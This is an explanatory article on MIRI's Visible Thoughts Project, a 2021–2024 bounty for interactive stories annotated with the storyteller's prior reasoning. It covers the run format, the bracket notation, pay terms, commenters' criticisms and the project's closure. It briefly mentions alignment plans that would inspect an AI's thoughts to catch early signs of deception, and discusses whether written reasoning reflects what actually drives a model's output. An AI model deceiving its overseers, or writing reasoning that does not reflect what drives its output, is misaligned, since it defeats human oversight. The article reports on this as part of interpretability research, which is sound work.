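# MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project: the 2021 bounty, its terms and the format of a run

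## What did MIRI want, and why did it offer a bounty?

The Visible Thoughts Project was an attempt to build a collection of interactive stories with the storyteller's thinking written alongside the story. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran the project from 2021 to 2024. It wanted to use the stories to train a language model, a program that learns to continue text, to write out readable reasoning before writing anything for its user. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced the project on its website on 29 November 2021, with a budget of $1.2 million to pay people who could supply the stories. The copy he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the username So8res (So8res 2021, *Visible Thoughts Project and Bounty Announcement*) is dated 30 November, probably because of a time zone difference.

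### MIRI before the announcement

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, then under another name, in 2000. It works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems, especially those more capable than people, to do what their makers intend. Yudkowsky is its senior research fellow and writes on decision theory and AI. He also wrote the fan novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which is relevant because he had the final say on whether the project's stories were good enough. Soares worked as a software engineer at Google before he came to MIRI, according to MIRI's *Our Team* page. He led MIRI until 2023, when he became its president.

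The project followed a research setback at MIRI. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Its aim was to find a way to build alignable AI without gradient descent, the method behind nearly all current systems, in which a training program gradually adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in that research to keep it as their main focus. They were looking for other plans, remained pessimistic about most of the rest of the field's proposals, and expected their own next directions to differ from the popular ones.

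The Visible Thoughts Project fits that forecast only in part. It used an ordinary language model, trained in the ordinary way, to test an assumption in other people's plans. It was also a large commitment for MIRI. The budget for the stories was roughly a sixth to a fifth of the $6 million to $7.5 million that MIRI had expected to spend in all of 2021.

### AI Dungeon and the dungeon master

In a role-playing game such as *Dungeons & Dragons*, one participant, the dungeon master (DM), invents the setting, steers the plot and sets challenges for the players. Each player controls a character by saying what it does. The players can try anything, so the DM has to improvise while keeping the world consistent with everything already said about it.

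AI Dungeon gives the DM's job to a language model. Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched the game in December 2019. A player types an action or a line of dialogue, and the software writes the next part of the story. *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021) called the result a "personalized, unpredictable adventure". The first versions ran on OpenAI's GPT-2 model. In July 2020 Latitude added a paid version that ran on OpenAI's newer GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with 1.5 billion for the largest GPT-2.

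Latitude's Nick Walton told Publishers Weekly, in *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020), that players noticed a "huge increase in quality" as soon as they got the new model. He was selling access to it at $10 a month, but at least one player with no stake in it agreed. Sotala (2020), in *GPT-3 space opera*, had found the older game amusing and "very quickly incoherent", but the GPT-3 version gave a perfectly fitting reply much of the time. Bartneck had the opposite experience. Within one short story he went from android to chicken, and from a space ship to an office to a chicken coop, and the game accepted every change. Free players got a weaker model than subscribers, which may explain some of the difference between these accounts. Soares wrote in the announcement that AIs were running dungeons "with modest success", which seems about right, since the prose was fluent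 but the game had more trouble keeping track of a world.

### The hypothesis

MIRI hypothesized that training language models to produce visible thoughts can make them more understandable. Soares added that it might also make them more capable, "though this is not the goal". A visible thought is a piece of written reasoning that comes before a piece of story text and is visible to the system's operators but not to the player. A thought might concern what has just happened in the fictional world, what the player is probably paying attention to, or where the tension in the plot currently lies.

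An ordinary record of a game like AI Dungeon contains only the player's actions and the DM's replies. A model trained on such records learns to produce replies, but nobody can say how it arrives at them. MIRI wanted records that also included the DM's thoughts, in the order they came. A model fine-tuned on these records (trained further on this smaller, specialised set) would produce some thoughts, then some story, then more thoughts after the player's next move, and it could draw on its earlier thoughts along the way.

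Soares distinguished such thoughts, which are "meant to play an active role in constructing the output", from explanations that an author adds afterwards. In his sample story, the hero, a new student at a magical academy, hears a shout in the distance. Before the DM writes another line for the player, the thoughts establish that the shout comes from Morven, a first-year fire mage who is out of sight and about to attack a zombie. They also establish that the hero's roommate, Lior, recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The player then reads only that Lior hopes Morven is not about to set the academy on fire. Someone who reads the thoughts knows about the zombie before the player does, and knows why Lior worries about the wrong thing.

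An explanation written after the story text would be much less useful, even if it contained the same words, because it would only have to sound plausible beside the text. If the thought comes first and the text depends on it, an operator can change the thought and watch the story change. If the operator makes Morven a healer, for example, Lior should no longer be worrying about fire. Soares wanted to watch the model plan, and then to check that intervening on the plan led to different but still sensible stories.

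He did not always keep to the distinction. Later in the same post he describes the project as getting models to output "interpretable intermediates producing explanations for their behavior", which sounds much closer to the after-the-fact kind. This may be loose wording. But everything MIRI hoped to learn depends on the thoughts helping to determine what the model writes, and putting them first does not by itself make the model use them.

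### Why fiction

MIRI chose a storytelling game to study AI safety for two reasons. English paragraphs were among the things AIs made best in 2021, and a dungeon master's decisions are unusually open to introspection. A suitable author can write down how and why they would produce the next passage in response to what the player has typed, though Soares thought this would take someone more introspective than most.

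Both conditions have to hold. If the model is bad at the task, researchers can learn little about the thoughts from its failures. There is also nothing to train on unless people can report how they do the task. Recognising a face would fail the second condition, because people do it instantly and can say almost nothing about how. Soares did not compare fiction with alternatives such as mathematics or programming, where reasoning is easier to check. He claimed only that running a text dungeon seemed "relatively possible" to annotate.

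The quality of the fiction was secondary. MIRI said in a later guide for its writers that it hardly mattered whether a story was very interesting or very simple, because the project was about how the story came into being. Soares asked for a world that responds coherently to its characters, but not for publishable prose.

### The contrast with Circuits

In 2021, researchers could also try to understand language models by studying their internals. The best-known work of this kind was Circuits, a line of research led by Chris Olah that examines a trained network's neurons and the connections between them to work out what they compute. If it succeeds, the evidence comes directly from the network's mechanism.

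MIRI called its project "less ambitious". It would leave the network a black box and train it to output readable text on the way to its answer. How the network produced that text internally was, in Soares's word, "unconstrained". He did not claim that this approach was better or more fruitful. He wrote that MIRI had said for years that Circuits-style work deserved all the money it could productively use, and that visible thoughts were a different place where somebody might make progress.

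The modesty was justified, since the two methods provide different things. Visible thoughts, if they work, take little effort to read, and an operator can follow them without knowing about neural networks. But they are still outputs of the network, so reading more of them can't settle whether they reflect how it really works.

### Evidence about other people's plans

MIRI's scientific motive started from the observation that many alignment proposals assume an AI will have thoughts that humans can interpret. MIRI cited a survey by Evan Hubinger and work by Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jan Leike, all alignment researchers. The claim that people will be able to inspect an AI's thinking well enough to catch early signs of deception, for instance, implicitly relies on this assumption. Other proposals need the AI's thoughts to resemble human thoughts, at least step by step, so that developers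 can train them against recorded human thoughts.

Soares wrote that he had little hope for these plans, "for a variety of reasons" that he left out of the post. He and Yudkowsky still wanted to find out how far a modern AI could be made to route its thinking through steps that people can read. The plans' first assumption was that this could be done, and nobody had much data either way.

Soares conceded that the people behind the proposals did not necessarily accept the experiment as a test of anything they were unsure about, and he invited them to suggest changes that would make it one. He also wrote that GPT-3 might prove "wholly unable" to use the data, in which case GPT-4 or some later system might manage. On that view, a failed training run would settle little, and the dataset could still be useful for later models.

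### A search for people who could lead

Soares also gave another purpose for the bounty. He wrote that he and Yudkowsky thought MIRI was currently held back by its limited capacity to carry out projects like this one. Yudkowsky had "a handful of ideas" that seemed worth pursuing, but MIRI lacked people who could understand what was promising about such an idea without taking much of his time, and then run the project without constant correction. Soares compared this to the familiar problem of finding good founders, with the added restriction that the founder has to care about somebody else's project.

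Yudkowsky had said much the same in early September 2021, when he answered questions from anonymous invitees in a chat that MIRI published that November. He told them he had "a few stupid ideas I could try to investigate in ML" (machine learning), but that trying them would take sizeable projects, staffed by trustworthy people, whose results stayed unpublished. As far as he could see, nobody had the capability to run such projects. He wanted to build that capability anyway, because he thought the situation was so grim that only an unforeseen "miracle" could rescue it, and even then people would need to be in place to exploit it. Soares also used the word "miracle" in the announcement when he explained why MIRI should build up its capacity.

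This helps explain why MIRI, rather than just hiring writers, offered most of the money to whoever could show a process for producing annotated stories in bulk. That person would presumably find and coordinate a pool of introspective authors, and MIRI hoped to keep working with that person afterwards. "If you're good at this, we're likely to make you an employment offer," Soares wrote. If the project went well, it might be the first in a series of prizes. If it failed, MIRI would still learn something about how to look for executives.

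MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), which reported the end of the project, described the same two hopes, neither of which came true. MIRI had thought the dataset "relatively promising", though a longshot, and had hoped the bounty might attract somebody able to build an organisation around it.

### Why MIRI went public

MIRI would have preferred to do this in private. Soares explained why under the heading "Notes on Closure", where closure means secrecy. He thought it plausible that training on annotated stories would make models more capable as well as more readable. Their stories might have more coherent plots, better-sustained tension and fictional worlds that contradicted themselves less often. The gains could also extend beyond fiction, and Soares acknowledged that the technique "would have to" generalise to help align advanced AI later on.

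MIRI's policy in such cases was to try the work in-house first, and to go public only if the benefits for alignment outweighed the likely boost to capabilities. By 2020 it already kept most of its research undisclosed by default. Yudkowsky went further in the September chat, arguing that AI researchers who publish their results use up the time left before somebody builds a dangerous system.

In mid-2021 MIRI tried to carry out the project privately, but the work went too slowly. Soares gave this as a reason for opening it up. He also noted that others were already publishing related explorations and results, and judged the plausible gains in capability to be "relatively modest". He did not show how he had weighed those gains against the benefits. The slow progress was probably the main reason. Yudkowsky complained in September that nobody seemed able to run closed projects of any size, though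 he did not mention MIRI's unsuccessful attempt that summer.

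## What did a run have to contain, and what counted as good?

A run is one complete interactive story between a dungeon master (DM) and a player, together with the DM's thoughts. It consists of steps, each a full round of play. MIRI asked for about 1,000 steps per run in the announcement and "a few hundred to a thousand" in its later guide for writers.

### The parts of a step

The announcement lists three components of a step. The thoughts come first and average about 250 words. The prompt follows, at about 50 words. Here "prompt" means the story text that the DM shows the player, rather than the current sense of an instruction typed to an AI. The action is the player's reply, of 2 to 20 words. MIRI added that the prompt and the action could each have a few thoughts of their own.

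The application form at the end of the same post required applicants to write units of six parts: thought, prompt, thought, action, thought, outcome. The earlier list leaves out the outcome, which is the DM's restatement of the player's action as part of the story. The example in the announcement includes outcomes, so the shorter list was probably just a loose description. MIRI's later guide used all six parts and named each one.

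The thoughts after the prompt and after the action serve narrow purposes, and writers could often leave them empty. After the prompt, the DM notes anything the prompt added to the world that might matter later. After the action, the DM works out what the player meant. In one of the guide's examples, the player types only that they want to get closer, and the DM has to decide who is getting closer to what. In the outcome, the character approaches some trees cautiously. The player never mentioned caution, so the DM gives reasons for it, based on both the character's situation and the needs of the story. Where the meaning is plain, the DM only has to change the grammatical person, so that "I try to run" becomes "You try to run".

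The outcome establishes what the player's input did in the story before the DM starts thinking about the next prompt. Players misspell words, write fragments and leave out whom they are talking to, and without the outcome the model would have to continue the story from that raw text.

At these averages, a 1,000-step run is about 300,000 words, roughly the length of three novels. The player would see only about a sixth of it.

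### The notation

Writers had to sort the thoughts by kind and mark them accordingly.

| Mark | What the thought is about | Instance in the academy example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The story's world (Watsonian) | Lior knows that Morven is a fire mage |
| (Parentheses) | The story as a story (Doylist) | The shout is there to introduce the premise |
| [Square brackets] | A fact worth remembering later | The roommate's name is Lior |
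| {Braces} | The DM's own thinking, for instance that the story is stuck | None |

The terms Watsonian and Doylist come from the Sherlock Holmes stories, which Doctor Watson narrates and Arthur Conan Doyle wrote. MIRI explained them with the example of a thief whom the characters meet in an alley. To explain why he is there, Watson would say the thief was on his way back from the pub. Doyle would say the characters were stuck, he had to get them a new clue, and the story could use some action. Both explanations are true, and a good DM typically needs both kinds of thought.

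The square brackets marked facts that a model might need after they no longer fit in its input. MIRI planned to feed the model some recent stretch of the run, and GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time, which is roughly 1,500 words or about five full steps. If the player's character sprains an ankle in step 12, a model writing step 40 won't have that fact in its input unless something adds it back. Marking such facts makes it possible to collect them, but MIRI did not explain in the announcement how they would be returned to the model.

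Braces were optional and marked moments when the DM noticed that the story had no obvious way forward, or that they had run out of ideas, and backed up to rethink. Marks could also be combined. For example, a note that the academy story is a quest of medium length has both brackets and parentheses, because it is a fact about the story that the DM should keep in mind.

In its later guide, MIRI marked the same distinctions with colours, red for Doylist thoughts and purple for Watsonian ones, and underlined the facts to remember. It explained the braces in a separate FAQ, along with what to do when the DM has to reject an action.

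### The academy example, step by step

The story of Lior and Morven in the announcement covers two steps. In the opening thoughts, the DM describes the main plot, a zombie attack on the academy where the protagonist, "Prota" for short, is a student. The DM then writes that the first prompt should tell the player who and where they are and contain a first surprising sign of the attack. The prompt can be longer than usual because it opens the story.

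The prompt does all this, but it also contains things the DM had not written down beforehand. Prota arrived late the night before and missed the tour. A roommate, Lior, has promised to help Prota get around. The two have just reached the dining hall for breakfast when they hear a shout in the distance. In the thoughts after the prompt, the DM notes in square brackets the new facts that Prota doesn't know the way around, that the roommate is Lior, and that Lior is male. The DM also notes, without brackets, that other people in the hall will have heard the shout and be reacting to it.

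The player asks what that was. The DM decides that Prota is talking to Lior, and in the outcome Prota asks him the question aloud.

The DM then works out Lior's answer through a series of small inferences. Lior knew the way to the dining hall, so he must have arrived earlier and taken the tour. He will have met the other students then, so he will know who is shouting. The shout is meant to introduce the premise of the story, so it should come from someone who has just discovered a zombie. The DM names this person Morven and notes in brackets that Morven is an aggressive fire mage. Lior can hear Morven but can't see the fight with the zombie, so he will worry about a fire, and he will tell Prota so honestly because they are on good terms.

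The next prompt is Lior's remark about Morven and the fire, which uses nearly all of these thoughts. According to the DM, Lior also knows where the shout came from, but he doesn't mention it. His last remark, that they have only just got here, draws on the first prompt, not these thoughts.

Much of the reasoning is about who knows what. A DM who lost track might have Lior mention the zombie, which he can't know about. A reader of the finished story would find Lior's actual line unremarkable and could hardly guess how many facts it depends on.

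### The longer sample and "Yo be real"

MIRI also provided a longer sample, a partial run of 30 pages and 12,267 words, which would be about 40 steps at 300 words each. Two people wrote it, and one of them explained their method on LessWrong, the forum where MIRI had invited comments on the announcement. They took turns, so the first author wrote an action, the second wrote the thoughts, the first wrote the prompt, and the second wrote the next action. A commenter with the username aron 2 credited the technique to Yudkowsky, so he was probably one of the two.

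With two authors and three parts, the roles swapped every round. Each author wrote for both the DM and the player, and neither wrote both a set of thoughts and the prompt it led to. The co-author said that this immediately showed when the thoughts had left something out. If the thoughts don't establish who is shouting, for example, whoever wrote them can't supply the answer from memory, because the other author writes the prompt. The method also resembles the training MIRI had in mind, in which the model would learn to write a prompt from the earlier story and the thoughts. However, a competent second author could ignore the thoughts and continue plausibly from the story alone.

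The sample contained deliberate mistakes. In some places the DM wrote the kind of nonsense AI Dungeon players knew well, and the player responded with a special command, "Yo be real", and an explanation of what was wrong. The DM then had to take the correction into account.

aron 2 guessed that this was meant to teach a model to obey such corrections, and objected that it would teach the mistakes as well. A neural network learns whatever recurs in its training data. If clever thoughts regularly lead to a foolish prompt, which the DM repairs only after a complaint, the model will learn to be foolish first and sensible second. That is a fair criticism of the training that MIRI sketched, in which the model would learn to predict each next thought and each next prompt in the run, apparently including the bad ones. An engineer could get around it by leaving the mistakes in the history and not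 training the model to reproduce them.

aron 2 proposed a different fix. The DM should write good thoughts and good prompts throughout, and the player should sometimes use the command anyway, without a good reason. The DM then accepts the correction. In aron 2's example, Lior is alarmed at the idea that the undead might jump over a wall. The player uses the command and insists that they can't, and that everybody knows it. The DM takes both claims as new facts, and concludes that Prota, who had suggested the jump, must have been joking. Lior roars with laughter, and the noise attracts the zombies, which have excellent hearing and turn out to be good climbers.

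The example is ingenious because the DM gives way to the player without contradicting the story so far. But a less skilful writer would find it hard to do this repeatedly, and the model would learn to defer to a player who is wrong. aron 2 wanted the model to defer even then, because the command is supposed to work whatever the model thinks. When MIRI later explained the basics of a run to its writers, it didn't mention the command.

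### What made a run good

MIRI did not publish a scoring scheme with the announcement, so writers had to infer Yudkowsky's standard from the samples and from talking to MIRI's staff. MIRI used the application partly to test whether they had done so. It asked applicants to describe an annotated run in their own words, then to write two six-part units they considered good, one they considered borderline and one they considered bad. In January 2022, MIRI added a further example, the first partial run it had accepted.

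The story's coherence mattered more than its literary merit. The sample's co-author added that a more coherent overall plot was better, and that writers had all the more reason to demonstrate one because existing systems failed at this. Writers did not need to plan an ending and foreshadow it, since that would be too much to expect of an author who has to respond to somebody else's actions.

Coherence included consistency with earlier steps. In an example from the later guide, a centaur stops the player's character in the woods and asks for his name and purpose. The player gives a false name and no purpose. The DM remembers from an earlier step that the character is called Jack, and so takes the answer as an attempt to hide his identity. A more forgetful DM might have started using the new name. MIRI told writers to expect such answers, because players rarely do exactly what the DM had in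 mind. Facts to remember included names, genders and species, lasting traits such as a fear of spiders, and important details of the setting or plot.

Writers had to show the thoughts that the DM needed for a clear and interesting prompt, but did not have to justify every detail in it. In the same scene, the DM had decided before the prompt only that a magical creature would appear. The prompt made it a centaur, and the thoughts after the prompt recorded that there are centaurs in this forest, which MIRI said was fine.

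This was a sensible concession, since nobody could write a story if they had to plan each word first. But it works against MIRI's hope that an untrained observer could read the model's thoughts and accurately predict what would happen next in the story. Someone who read the thoughts in this scene would have predicted a creature, but not a centaur. That matters little if the centaur is only decoration, but more if it is the only creature in the forest that can talk.

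The DM had to address the player in the second person and the present tense ("you step through the gate"), in outcomes as well as prompts. Authors could give the protagonist any name, but they had to write "Prota" in the thoughts, and only there. The setting could be fantasy, science fiction or everyday life, and the tone could be anything from scary to silly.

### Trouble with writing thoughts first

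The most informative criticism came from people who tried the format. SD Marlow, a LessWrong commenter, started a run and soon had trouble writing the thoughts before the prompt, as the format required, because some details and game mechanics came to mind only while writing the prompt. Marlow then added a section called LOGIC below each prompt to explain why it had come out as it did. With this arrangement Marlow "found a rhythm", but averaged 185 words per step, well short of the 300 or so that MIRI expected.

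MIRI's format already had a place for details that arise in the prompt, as Lior and the centaur show. But the thoughts after a prompt record only what is new, and Marlow wanted to record why. A reason written below the prompt is the sort of after-the-fact explanation MIRI was trying to avoid. A writer who discovers a reason late has to leave it out, put it after the prompt, or insert it before the prompt as though it had been there all along. The finished run would not show which thoughts had come first. The format made it tempting to add thoughts afterwards, and Marlow, one participant, got the impression that writers were doing so from the project's Discord server, where they talked with MIRI's staff.

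aron 2 had trouble with the brackets. Deciding whether a thought belonged in parentheses, square brackets or both was itself a thought, one that never got written down, and it interrupted the writing. MIRI's own example shows how unclear the choice could be, since the summary of the main plot has square brackets but no parentheses, although it is surely about the story as a story. aron 2 suggested dropping the marks, collecting perhaps one and a half times as much text and letting the model work out the categories. But aron 2 also saw what the marks might be for. If researchers want to edit only what the model remembers, or only its ideas about the plot, they need to know which thoughts those are.

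The commenter aron 2 also did not recognise a DM's thinking in a list of short sentences, because much of that thinking is not verbal. As a DM, aron 2 keeps a picture of the world in mind, updates it as time passes in the game, even when the player does nothing, and regularly checks how far the plot has got. Another commenter pointed out that human game masters plan a great deal at the start, give little thought to many exchanges and think hard at the critical moments. This commenter suggested recording game masters as they thought aloud. MIRI's 250 words were an average, so a writer could vary the amount, but a form with a space for thoughts before every prompt encourages people to fill it in evenly.

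### Real thoughts or notes for a machine?

Marlow also disliked MIRI's example, calling it "very on-rails", meaning that the player had little influence on where the story went. It had plenty of exposition and no real game mechanics. Marlow thought a good DM anticipates what players will do and entertains them with traps and dead ends, so the thoughts should include branches the player never takes. Another problem is that an author who writes both roles knows the DM's plans, which the player isn't supposed to know. Marlow compared this to playing chess against yourself.

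The player in MIRI's two-step example seems rather obedient, asking only questions that move the plot along. The later guide is better in this respect, since its player lies to a centaur. MIRI also let two people split the roles, which would help with the chess problem, at least if they kept their plans from each other.

The more serious complaint was about the thoughts. In a four-page sample, they looked to Marlow like answers to multiple-choice questions about the text, with nothing about how somebody had crafted the story. Marlow later said that "actual thoughts of the DM" was the wrong description of what MIRI wanted, because the runs it accepted seemed to spell out the common sense that language models lacked. Marlow thought machine learning as a whole was the wrong approach to general AI, and may not have been inclined to be generous. Still, the description fits much of the academy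 example, which includes thoughts no human DM would need to spell out, such as that Prota is talking to Lior or that Lior can't see a fight happening elsewhere.

MIRI seems to have wanted both a faithful record of a person's thinking and a set of notes from which somebody else could write the next prompt. These aims conflict, because a faithful record would be patchy and skip everything obvious, while the notes have to include the obvious, and the two-author method rewards writers for including it. The notes are probably more useful for training a model, but it isn't quite right to describe them as the thoughts a human author would have while acting as DM.

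Several commenters asked why MIRI needed new stories. One suggested that it would be cheaper to pay people to add commentary to existing books. Others mentioned annotated screenplays, videos in which players talk through a game, and a booklet of chess games in which the player had explained most of his moves. Someone who had tried annotating finished text replied that it was "much more difficult" than thinking their own thoughts and writing the prompt that resulted. Most of the work was in the thoughts anyway, so ready-made prompts saved little effort and made the thoughts harder to write.

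This was one person's experience, and a paid annotator with practice might have found it easier. MIRI also had a reason of principle to refuse commentary on a finished book, which explains a text that already exists. Another commenter proposed a test of how much that mattered. MIRI could hide the thoughts in a finished run, have a second team invent new ones to fit the story, and reward that team if judges mistook its version for the original. If the judges couldn't tell the difference, it would be hard to justify paying extra for thoughts that really came before the text.

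## What did MIRI pay, and how did the terms change?

MIRI set aside the first $200,000 of the $1.2 million for ten runs, at $20,000 each, and would pay for acceptable runs in the order they arrived. It offered the other $1 million to whoever could show a way to produce 100 more. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) summarized this task as making the dataset ten times larger. MIRI intended the winner to spend some of the $1 million on producing the 100 runs and keep the rest.

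MIRI would pay the million once it was convinced that an applicant's process could scale, even if the applicant had not finished 100 runs. It might divide the money if several applicants reached a similar standard at about the same time. It gave no formula for either decision.

MIRI also offered to cover promising applicants' expenses in advance, including small salaries and the cost of hiring writers. It would deduct the advance from any prize, so a team that had received $8,000 would get another $12,000 for delivering an accepted run. The deduction applied only "if they receive prizes", so a team whose run MIRI rejected apparently didn't have to pay anything back. Teams could also get desks in Berkeley, some operational help and weekly check-ins with staff, all in limited supply.

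To get this support, applicants had to complete the exercise in writing good, borderline and bad units and add their own commentary on a run. If MIRI liked the result, its senior research staff would arrange a 20-minute video call. Anyone who only wanted the prize money could skip the application, email a finished run and collect $20,000 if MIRI accepted it. But MIRI strongly recommended getting in touch first, since the decision to pay was "entirely and unilaterally" up to Yudkowsky or his delegates.

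### Was the pay any good?

At MIRI's estimate of 300,000 words per run, the first ten runs would earn about 6.7 cents a word. The next 100 would earn about 3.3 cents, before the organiser took a share. A commenter on LessWrong objected that 3.3 cents was too little to attract skilled writers, because most publications paid 6 to 10 cents. The commenter added that the work was too odd to help a writer's career, and that most skilled writers would rather write ordinary short fiction.

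This was a fair comparison for the second part of the budget, but the rate for the first ten runs was within the commenter's range. The comparison also treats the thoughts as finished prose, whereas MIRI hoped that practised authors could write them roughly as a stream of consciousness. Some people wanted to do the work anyway, including one volunteer who offered to play the dungeon master for a dollar a step, a twentieth of the initial rate, because it sounded fun.

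How well the bounty paid depends mostly on how fast an author could write. MIRI guessed that a run would take a skilled author about two months, which works out at $10,000 a month for the first ten runs and $5,000 a month for the rest. Finishing in two months, or about 42 working days, would mean writing around 7,000 words a day. At 2,000 words a day, a more ordinary pace for a novelist, a run would take seven months, and even the higher rate would come to less than $3,000 a month.

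The budget was also tight for an organiser. MIRI estimated that the 100 runs would take 20 author-years, so the $1 million would cover $50,000 per author-year with nothing left over. To keep a worthwhile prize, an organiser would have had to find authors who were cheaper or faster than MIRI's estimate assumed.

### A lottery for writers

A more serious objection was that a writer had to produce roughly 600 pages without knowing whether Yudkowsky would like them, or whether ten other people would finish first. One commenter called this a lottery that would attract only people who had plenty of spare time and were willing to take big risks.

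Another commenter, a creative writing teacher, was the sort of person MIRI might have wanted and was thinking about starting a run. But the teacher worked full time and had little hope of beating ten people who didn't. The teacher wanted to submit a sample and be assured that a complete run of the same quality, delivered by a certain date, would earn a certain sum. An organiser couldn't credibly promise this either, because a rival might take the money first. The teacher warned that if much of the budget was still unspent eight months later for lack of good runs, it might be because people in this position had held back.

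A researcher from EleutherAI, a group that trains openly available language models, offered to help train MIRI's model for free but disliked how much MIRI was asking each person to write. The researcher argued that it is easier to find 1,000 people who can write 60 pages each than 100 people who can write 600, and that if someone gives up halfway, the project loses 30 pages instead of 300.

MIRI replied that long runs were easier to write, page for page. With 1,000 steps, an author can start from a premise and improvise. To get somewhere interesting within 100 steps, the author needs a careful plot that also works whatever the player does. This was why MIRI had not produced a complete short run as an example. The argument has some merit, but it addresses the effort per page, and the critics were worried about how many pages a writer had to produce at the risk of not being paid.

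MIRI relaxed the length requirement somewhat, saying it would be "ecstatic" to receive coherent short runs and would pay for them in proportion to their length. When someone asked for a figure, it suggested $2,000 for each of the first 50 runs of 100 steps, after which it might also want five long ones. It called this a non-binding "handwave" and told anyone serious to ask again more formally. Fifty short runs would have cost $100,000, leaving exactly enough of the first $200,000 for five full-length runs.

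That would have reduced the work a writer had to risk to about 60 pages, but it rested on an informal remark in a comment thread. Marlow, who had tried the format, thought even 100 steps was too long to wait for a verdict and advised writers to submit their work after about 20. Marlow also suggested that MIRI reserve $6,000 for any writer who submitted a good first act of 100 steps, for a complete story of at least 300. This would have ended the race between writers without obliging MIRI to pay for bad work. Finally, Marlow asked MIRI to tell everyone the reason if it rejected a run for a single fault.

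### Rivals, partners and data companies

One commenter found the contest "really off-putting" because it seemed to reward people for looking out for themselves when the work was so obviously collaborative. MIRI answered that the ten prizes could go to different groups, that it might ask more than one group to contribute to the 100 runs, and that cooperation between them would hardly be a problem. But it did not want everybody to collaborate on the first ten runs and then disband, because it was using those runs to look for people who could go on to produce 100.

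So the quickest way to get ten good runs was one that MIRI did not particularly want. Another commenter defended MIRI's preference, arguing that dealing with a single distributor is less work than managing a hundred authors.

People looked for partners anyway. One commenter set up the Discord server, partly to work out how authors should share the credit. Others proposed a team of three or four writers, or offered to recruit 10 to 20 people from role-playing communities and universities. At least two people volunteered to write but said they wouldn't be much good at running a project. MIRI had expected such writers to be easier to find than project leaders.

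Several commenters asked why MIRI did not hire a company that supplies human-written data to order, such as Surge or Scale. Someone pointed out that an applicant could buy the runs from such a company and claim the bounty, and wondered whether that would be in the spirit of the offer. The terms seem to have allowed it, since MIRI expected the organiser to hire writers. A company would already have had a way to find and pay people, but it would still have had to learn what Yudkowsky wanted, and MIRI would not have gained a new colleague.

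Hiring a data company was probably a realistic option, at least a little later. In the comments on *Why we're not founding a human data for alignment org*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an employee of Surge, one such company, wrote that helping alignment researchers was one of its main goals and that it could write instructions, build interfaces and check quality for them. This was partly advertising, but another commenter who had worked with Surge for some months was also enthusiastic. It is unclear whether MIRI ever approached such a company.

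### From prizes to piecework

MIRI released an FAQ in December 2021 and revised it in early January. By then it was offering $20 a step for partial runs that met the quality bar, for at least the first 5,000 steps it received. This was the same rate as $20,000 for a full run, but writers no longer had to finish a run to get paid.

On 19 January 2022, MIRI announced that it had an example of a successful partial run. A team led by the LessWrong user Vanilla_cabs had written 266 steps, for which MIRI said it would pay $5,320. These steps, a little over a quarter of one run, were all that MIRI had accepted seven weeks after announcing the bounty. The team was still extending the story. MIRI told other writers that Vanilla_cabs could demonstrably meet the standard and was open to paid consulting.

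By early 2023, MIRI was paying applicants for trial work. *Open Thread 262*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post apparently from that time, included a notice that MIRI would pay $100 for good first attempts and might hire the writers to produce more. According to MIRI's guide, applicants got $100 for reading the instructions carefully and submitting 6 to 8 steps, with less than a page on how the story might continue. If the reviewers liked the sample, the applicant wrote another 5 steps for $50 and received more detailed feedback. Those who passed got a contract at $10 a step, paid monthly or after every 100 steps.

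On 14 March 2023, MIRI announced that the $20,000 prizes were "no longer available" and that it would pay $10 a step for all new runs. Writers whose runs it had approved for full production before January 2023 kept their existing rate until they finished. It is unclear from the wording whether writers had claimed all ten prizes or MIRI had withdrawn the rest. The table below compares the rates, assuming 300 words per step.

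| Terms | Per step | Per word |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 runs, at $20,000 each | $20 | 6.7 cents |
| Next 100 runs, for $1 million in total | $10, including the organiser's share | 3.3 cents |
| Partial runs under the FAQ | $20 | 6.7 cents |
| First trial, $100 for 6 to 8 steps | $12.50 to $16.67 | 4.2 to 5.6 cents |
| Second trial, $50 for 5 steps | $10 | 3.3 cents |
| Contract for new runs from March 2023 | $10 | 3.3 cents |

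MIRI paid by the step, so writers earned more per word if they kept their steps short. Marlow's average step of 185 words would have earned 10.8 cents a word at the old rate and 5.4 cents at the new one, if MIRI accepted thoughts that brief.

The trial solved most of the lottery problem. Writers now had to produce only about 2,000 words to learn whether MIRI was interested. They got feedback on that sample and didn't have to race anyone. This was close to what the creative writing teacher had asked for at the start, though at half the original rate. MIRI kept sole discretion over payment and could also modify and reuse a run without naming the author.

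MIRI had also taken over much of the organiser's job, presumably because nobody had come forward who could do it well. Its reviewers assessed the samples and coached the applicants, writers submitted their steps through a web app made for the project, and MIRI dealt with each author directly. MIRI warned in the guide that the reviewers were "pretty busy" and told writers to send a reminder if they hadn't heard back in a few days. The new rate of $10 a step equalled what the $1 million would have paid for the 100 runs, but no organiser took a share.

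### Closure

On 12 October 2023, MIRI stopped recruiting writers and said it would reject anything submitted after that date. It announced in its May 2024 newsletter that it was shutting the project down, and added a notice to the original announcement on 31 May 2024. The corresponding notice in the guide is dated 31 May 2023, which is evidently a mistake, because the project would then have ended more than four months before recruitment stopped.

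MIRI's two original hopes had been disappointed, and it also gave the passage of time as a reason. Machine learning had moved on, and a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be useful if it arrived two or more years later. MIRI had been less worried about this in 2021. When the EleutherAI researcher objected that no existing model could make full use of such long runs, MIRI replied that it could leave the dataset as a challenge for later systems, and that it could do some longer-term planning. But that reply relied on the dataset existing fairly soon and on later systems still needing it.

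MIRI thanked the "many writers and other support staff" who had contributed over two and a half years. In its two closing notices, it did not say how many runs they had completed or how much it had paid them, or mention releasing the data. Soares had written in 2021 that MIRI planned to report prize awards publicly, but the $5,320 for Vanilla_cabs's partial run is the only specific award in MIRI's announcements and newsletters about the project. Those documents do not show whether MIRI received even one full run, let alone the ten it had first asked for.

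## Could the experiment have shown how a model thinks?

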